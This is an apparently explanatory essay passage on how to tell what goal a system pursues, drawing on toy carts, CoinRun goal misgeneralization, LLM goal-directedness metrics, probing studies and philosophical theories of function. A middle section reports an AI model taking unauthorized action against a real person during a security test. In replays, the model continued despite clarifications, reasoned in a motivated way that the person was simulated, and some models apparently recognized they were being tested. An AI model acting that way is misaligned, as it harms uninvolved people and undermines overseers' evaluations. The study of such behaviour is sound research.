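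To test whether the mouse wants the right-hand square for its own sake, an experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in every square, then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to adapt, but one that wants to be in that square does. Similarly, the observer could fit the cart with a charger that works everywhere in the corridor, then swap the wires. A cart that can learn and cares only about its battery has no reason to relearn the buttons. The test works only if the cart has noticed the new charger, because otherwise it would keep seeking the lamp as a way to charge.

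Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments can identify every decision in a system and the objectives behind it. The proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently. It also assumes that only decisions respond to their consequences in this way, which rules out false positives in advance.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test in machine learning for separating rival goals used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained systems on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the systems often ran past it to the end of the level.

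The systems still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain why they missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system's skills carry over to a new setting but the goal its designers intended does not.

The result is strong evidence against "get the coin" as a prediction of what these systems do. It is less clear whether they could recognize the coin. It was on the screen, but a network that never had to look for a coin may not have learned to tell one from the background. The test also doesn't distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall at the end", which would require a level that ends on the left.

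### Weak pursuit or weak ability

Nobody can check a language model's abilities by driving it with a remote control. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, infer them from simpler tasks instead. They then ask how much of its ability a model uses when the same skills are part of a larger task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

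Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and its towers average 17.4 cm. It achieves 2.4 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices, so its score is 0.8. A model that measures badly can still score 1 with a mediocre tower if that tower is the best it could have built. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

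In one of the four main tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The model can measure as often as it likes. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm.

To find out how well the model could do, the researchers separately had it estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. In 10,000 simulations, they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

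Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most failed to use their full abilities on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information, where they often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

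A low score has several possible explanations. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the usual decline in performance on long inputs, but combining several skills may be a separate skill that the simple tasks don't test. The method also assumes that the model's goal is the one stated in the prompt. A model that measures each block once and then builds may be making a weak effort to build the tallest tower, or it may be fully committed to building a decent tower in as few steps as possible.

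The researchers also measured persistence directly by counting how many measurements each model took when estimating a single height, since each extra measurement helps less than the last. But language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may reflect a loop rather than determination.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability could help with cases such as their cheese-craving stone. The formula avoids crediting the stone with a goal. The stone's actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so its score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

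### Whether a mistaken belief explains the conduct

A system with a harmless goal can do harm if it is wrong about the facts. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's output had described the person as a simulated part of the exercise. The model may have acted because of this mistake, or it may have been pursuing its task whether or not the person was real. Only the first explanation predicts that it would stop if given the correct information.

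Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran that test by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the key moment and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the person was real and unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications the model continued the attack in every replay.

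The researchers also asked the model direct questions instead of letting it continue. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. If these answers reflect what the model believed while it was working, a mistaken belief is a poor explanation for its behavior in the replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behavior may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real, and all 15 concluded that the person was simulated. If a model tends to believe whatever lets it finish its task, giving it better information doesn't guarantee better beliefs, and the third step of a separating test fails.

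Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect than the clarifications alone. The model continued in only 3 of 25 replays, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of finishing the task no matter what. The result fits better with a goal of finishing the task within stated limits while giving little weight to who might get hurt, although that goal doesn't explain the three exceptions. The model may also have been continuing a plan that its summary described as already under way.

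Another possibility is that the model realized it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5, but it is why they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never completed an attack in those 100 scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models have better aims or are just better at recognizing tests.

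Two models can also refrain from the same action for different reasons. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed an attack in any scenario. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If the stated reasons are the real ones, removing the obstacles should change what GPT-5.5 does but not what Opus 5.5 does.

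### Reading maps and plans from a language model

An observer who could read a system's beliefs directly wouldn't have to rely on its answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. The researchers made 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

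The first tests were behavioral. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance, which counts against rival goals such as "head for the top right". The model also succeeded in every run when it had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its path.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Tests that used only grids with doors could not have revealed this tendency to collect useless keys.

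To look inside the model, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Each probe took the coordinates of a square and the activity just before the model started to reason, and predicted what was in that square. The predictions were right about 70% of the time, with a best result of 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. A simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids, the most likely positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

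The researchers then checked whether the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. The last column of the table shows what share of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded map.

| Grid width | Best moves on the true grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
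| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Similarly, a cart that is seeking the lamp can fail to reach it because of a faulty sensor.

The evidence for this conclusion is only suggestive. Some wrong moves would fit a decoded map by chance even if the model never used it. The true grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map at every size, which is odd if the decoded map shows what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happens because they reduced a blurry map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better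 than the true grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so some of that improvement is automatic.

Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of them predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned, and 66.5% from activity afterward. For the next five moves together, activity from before the reasoning worked better, with 7.3% of sequences entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but beating that is easy because routes often continue in a straight line. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning may shift the model's internal activity from the layout of the grid toward the next move.

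### When an inner state is a goal

A probe can find information that the system never uses. To check for this, researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from a different situation and see whether its behavior changes. Arghal and colleagues used activity from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. The decoded maps may therefore be a by-product of the computation that chooses the moves.

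An inner state can affect behavior without being a goal. Suppose an engineer finds a memory slot in the cart's controller that always contains the number of the lamp's cell. When the engineer overwrites it with 1, the cart drives to cell 1. The slot could hold the cart's destination or its belief about where the lamp is, and a lamp-seeking cart would go to cell 1 in either case.

The engineer could test whether the slot holds a belief or a goal by adding a display that the controller uses to report the lamp's position. If overwriting the slot changes the display as well as the trip, the slot probably holds a belief. If overwriting changes only the trip, and the cart heads for cell 1 from every starting cell, the slot is a better candidate for a goal.

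By this standard, the decoded maps are evidence about beliefs. A model that had to avoid the goal square would also need to represent where the square was, so its map might look the same. Giving the model the same grids with the opposite instruction would show which parts of its activity depend on its goal.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* tests for goal-directedness in general, without identifying the goal. Its score is the ratio of the probabilities that a policy came from each of two sources, such as solving for a randomly chosen reward function and picking actions at random. If a classifier gives 80% to the first source and 20% to the second, the score is 4. In small decision problems with ten states, the most useful clue was how often the policy stays put, and policies that stayed put less often scored higher. The lamp-seeking cart stays put in one of its seven cells,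 while a cart with randomly chosen actions would stay put in three on average, if pushing against a wall counts as staying put.

The researchers also trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. In some versions, only one randomly chosen piece of each text counted toward the training score, to imitate rare rewards. In others, every piece counted, to imitate frequent rewards. A classifier learned to tell the versions apart using their internal activity, and it still ranked them correctly on a different set of math problems.

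The classifier had therefore found a lasting trace of how the models were trained. This is weak evidence that the models had goals, because scoring one random piece of text doesn't give a model a distant outcome to aim for. A classifier could detect the difference in training even if none of the models had a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can work, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used another classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. A goal may therefore have no common signature across separately trained networks. The difference could still be present in each network, since running two of them on the same inputs could reveal which task each had learned. Researchers who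 study one network at a time, as Arghal and colleagues did, don't need a common signature.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse may learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing inside this mouse distinguishes cheese from a yellow block, so an observer who says its goal is cheese is relying on what is yellow in its surroundings. Replacing the cheese with a yellow block would show how much that description depends on the surroundings.

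Other systems may reach a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, and they conclude that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. A simpler example would be a cart with a light sensor at each end and a motor that drives it toward whichever end is brighter until the two readings match. The cart goes to the lamp in both interventions, but an engineer who searched it for a destination or a map would find neither.

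L still describes this cart well, although the cart isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The observer can also look inside to see where L is likely to fail. The wiring compares only brightness, so a floodlight in cell 0 should draw the cart away from a dim lamp in cell 5.

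## Goals fixed by design, selection or training

*Etiological* accounts, named after the Greek word for "cause", define a system's goal as the effect that explains why the system exists or has its present form. An engineer may find no destination inside the cart with two light sensors, but its builder probably wired it that way because this wiring takes carts to lamps. On an etiological account, reaching lamps would therefore be the cart's goal. Philosophers developed these accounts mainly to explain functions, meaning what organs, behaviors and tools are for.

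### From Wright's formula to selected effects

Larry Wright, the philosopher who discussed the plankton, proposed an influential version in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Wright held that the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they make noise, so only pumping is a function. Similarly, the cart's wiring takes it to the lamp and warms its motor, but the builder chose the wiring only for the first effect. The builder's reason for choosing the wiring therefore excludes the waste heat as a goal, which the end-state rule did not.

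The formula also covers cases it shouldn't. A man grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current, which flows through him because he is holding the pole. The formula therefore implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright conceded this and later required the effect to be some kind of benefit. The second condition also seems to rule out malfunction, because a heart that has stopped doesn't pump.

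Later accounts look only at the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, describes two ways in which an item can have a *proper function*:

- It is a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and it exists partly because they did. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes for hearts.
- It is the product of something that has the function itself and normally performs it by making such items. The first lamp-seeking cart wasn't a copy of anything, but it can get its function from the builder's intention.

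Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, takes a trait's proper function to be the effect for which natural selection favored it. In physiology, this effect is what earlier instances of the trait did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, which led selection to favor the genes behind the trait.

These accounts explain how an effect can be part of the reason its cause exists. Garson, a philosopher of biology, gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Zebras have stripes today partly because earlier zebras with stripes suffered less from flies and left more offspring.

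One objection is that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan answers that the definition is of what functions are, not of what people have in mind when they mention them. People could likewise recognize water before anyone knew it was H₂O.

### Hearts that don't pump

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. According to Garson, a trait's history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A trait can have a function without often succeeding at it. Most of an animal's mating displays may fail, but their function is still to attract mates.

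Etiological accounts have a clear advantage over rules based on what a system usually does. The builder made the cart to reach the lamp, so L is its function even if a jammed sensor makes it miss the lamp on every run. Someone repairing the cart then knows what it should do.

Millikan also argues that accounts based on present behavior implicitly rely on history. A mouse tends to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen, so we have to add "under normal conditions". Millikan thinks we need something like the conditions in which the behavior helped earlier mice to survive. Average conditions for mice won't do, because if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, average conditions would be a vacuum, in which the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. The best conditions for mice would include a world without cats, so they won't work either.

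An observer of the cart can avoid part of this problem by listing the conditions of each test, such as a charged battery and a lit lamp. But a list doesn't explain why a jammed sensor counts as a fault rather than just another condition that changes the cart's behavior.

### Flies, food and small dark things

A system's selection history can also fit more than one description of its goal. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and this fed its ancestors because such things were usually flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't tell from selection whether the frog's detector is for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things. If the two always occurred together, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The choice of description affects what counts as an error. If an experimenter drags a dark pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, that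 is a mistake if the frog is after flies or food, but not if it is after small, dark, moving things.

The usual account is that selection favors a trait for the effects that made a difference to survival. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This account excludes side effects, but it doesn't settle whether a frog's goal is to catch food or to catch small, dark, moving things. Both made a difference, because responding to small, dark, moving things got the frog its food, and the food kept it alive.

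The same problem arises with any chain of useful effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an antelope gene that changes the shape of the animal's hemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, eat better grass and resist disease. Selection favored the gene for all of these effects, so its history alone doesn't identify one of them as its function.

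Philosophers mostly discuss the frog as a puzzle about what its visual state represents. Millikan argues that the signal means "frog food", because the feeding system that uses it helped the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food. Neander focuses on the eyes and brain, which produce the signal. They can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favored them for responding to nutrients, and Neander concludes that the signal means "something small, dark and moving". David Papineau accepts that there may be no definite answer for an animal as simple as a frog. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and proposes another.

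The cart's history can sometimes separate L from F when its behavior can't. Suppose a builder tests 50 controllers with the lamp in cell 5 and keeps the ones that stop there. The builder selected for reaching the light if the test was a reading from a light meter on each cart, and for reaching cell 5 if it was a number painted on the floor. Both tests would keep the same controllers, so an observer also has to know which one the builder used.

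### Bacteria and magnets

Some ocean bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can instead steer them up into oxygenated water, where they die. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked whether the bacteria are then making a mistake. The magnets have failed if they are for finding oxygen-free water, but they have worked if they are for following the local magnetic field.

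Giving the bacteria a second way to find the sediment wouldn't settle whether their target is the sediment or something nearer. If they also had light sensors, their near target could be "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore suggested that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect something has a definite distant target, because no fixed list of nearer targets would cover every way it could learn. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the creature dies. Dretske's suggestion also seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken.

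Millikan chooses the distant target, less oxygen, because the mechanisms that use the signal from the bacteria's magnet benefit only if it points that way. Neander instead asks which response was the means to which. Selection favored the frog's visual system for responding to light from small, dark objects because this was its means of responding to the objects, so the objects are the target. This test can't identify oxygen as the bacteria's target, because a lack of oxygen doesn't turn a magnet. At most, it favors the Earth's field over the field right next to the bacteria.

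A floodlight in cell 0 corresponds to the bar magnet in the earlier example. It misleads the cart if the cart's target is the lamp, but driving to it is a success if the target is the strongest light on the cart's sensors.

### A copy with no history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy papers, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still held that Swampman would have no thoughts, because it had never met Davidson's friends or learned any words. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and denied it beliefs and intentions because it had no evolutionary history. On an etiological account, Swampman's heart has no function either.

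Many people find this hard to accept. Suppose lightning in a scrapyard assembles an exact copy of the lamp-seeking cart. The copy has the same controller and follows the lamp to cell 0. If the two carts are physically identical and behave the same way in the same surroundings, it is hard to see how their histories could matter to what either of them does.

Defenders usually accept the strange verdict that the double's heart has no purpose. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. Nothing nearly as complex and well suited to surviving has ever come about by accident, so the appearance of purpose is a reliable sign of the right history. It is still only a sign, just as red litmus paper indicates acidity without being what makes something acidic.

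Dretske replies with an example in which a storm in a junkyard happens to produce a copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He thinks the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel and so there is nothing it is failing to do. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, takes the same view of Swampman's organs, holding that thinking is no more the function of his brain than making good soup for cannibals is.

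Critics answer that science should classify things by what they can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this standard would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys but exclude those of many people on dialysis.

These replies are a reasonable defense of history as the source of standards, but they don't make history necessary for prediction. Millikan accepts that someone could learn a lot about Davidson, including that he speaks French with an accent, by studying Swampman, because the two have the same inner makeup. An observer can likewise predict what the scrapyard cart will do from its controller, including what will happen if its sensor jams next week, but nothing in the cart's history makes the jam a fault.

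### What selection favors and what its products pursue

A system may not pursue the effect that explains why it exists, even when its history is clear. A *success metric* is the quantity that determines what a process of selection or training keeps. A *target state* is a state that the resulting system acts to bring about. The success metric of natural selection is, roughly, how well an organism passes on its genes, but organisms don't calculate this. They act on adaptations that helped their ancestors pass on genes. People may want sex without wanting babies, even if babies are the reason selection favored the desire.

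The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to illustrate the difference between what a trait was selected for and what the animals that have it pursue. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so selection favors the mutation. But these kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

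Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state that red causes in the kimu represents something like "fewer snorf this way". Carolyn Price defends this reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. That may be so, but the reading would lead an observer to predict that the kimu will stay away from the flag. Neander's account avoids this prediction because the kimu's eyes respond to red, not to the absence of snorf.

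Papineau's theory of desire faces a similar problem, since it identifies what a desire is for with the effect that led selection to favor it. The theory also has trouble with new desires. Someone might want to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots for horns, which probably nobody has wanted before. Papineau can reply that the desire combines older concepts, but then history no longer fixes the goal directly.

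Training can also create functions, if Garson is right that selection doesn't require copying. An infant may learn that a piercing cry attracts its father's attention better than a quieter one. The piercing cry then persists because it has this effect, and Garson thinks that is enough to give it a function. Reinforcement learning is similar, because it strengthens behaviors that earned reward and weakens others. One objection is that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, yet their hardness isn't for resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring the competing items to belong to a population.

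Suppose an algorithm trains the cart with the lamp always in cell 5, a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the lamp and a discount factor of 0.9. From cell 2, controllers that follow L, F and M all earn 8.1. From cell 0, L and F earn about 6.6, while M stops in cell 3 and earns nothing. Training from both cells would therefore eliminate M but could produce either L or F.

If it produces F, the success metric is still reward for being at the lamp, but the target state is cell 5. Under the etiological rule, this cart's function is to reach the lamp, because that is what earned the reward. When someone moves the lamp to cell 0, the cart goes to cell 5, which is a failure under the rule. The CoinRun systems that ran past the coin had a similar history.

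The success metric is more useful for predicting a system that is still learning. If training continues with the lamp in cell 0, the cart will stop earning reward in cell 5 and will tend to learn to go to the lamp instead. If training has ended, the reward no longer changes the controller, so the cart will keep going to cell 5.

### The designer's intention and the next move

The table compares four carts that start in cell 2 with the lamp in cell 0.

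| Cart | Function according to its history | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Built to reach the lamp, with a working sensor | L | Cell 0 |
| Built to reach the lamp, with the jammed sensor | L | Cell 5 |
| Rewarded for reaching the lamp, but learned F | L | Cell 5 |
| Accidental copy of the first cart | None | Cell 0 |

The first three carts have the same function but don't all go to the same place. The first and fourth go to the same place, but only the first has a function. An observer who knew only what the designers wanted would mispredict where the second and third carts go and have no prediction for the fourth.

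Sometimes the designer's intention doesn't settle the function either. A builder who never imagined that anyone would move the lamp may have had no intention that distinguishes L from F. Functions can also change while the design stays the same. An emu's wings are no longer for flying, although its ancestors' wings were. To allow for such changes, some philosophers count only recent selection. Suppose a company now makes the lamp-seeking cart only because customers use it to watch leaking pipes in cell 5, where they also keep a lamp. On this view, the function of the newest carts may be F, even though the carts will still leave the pipes and follow the lamp if someone moves it to cell 0.
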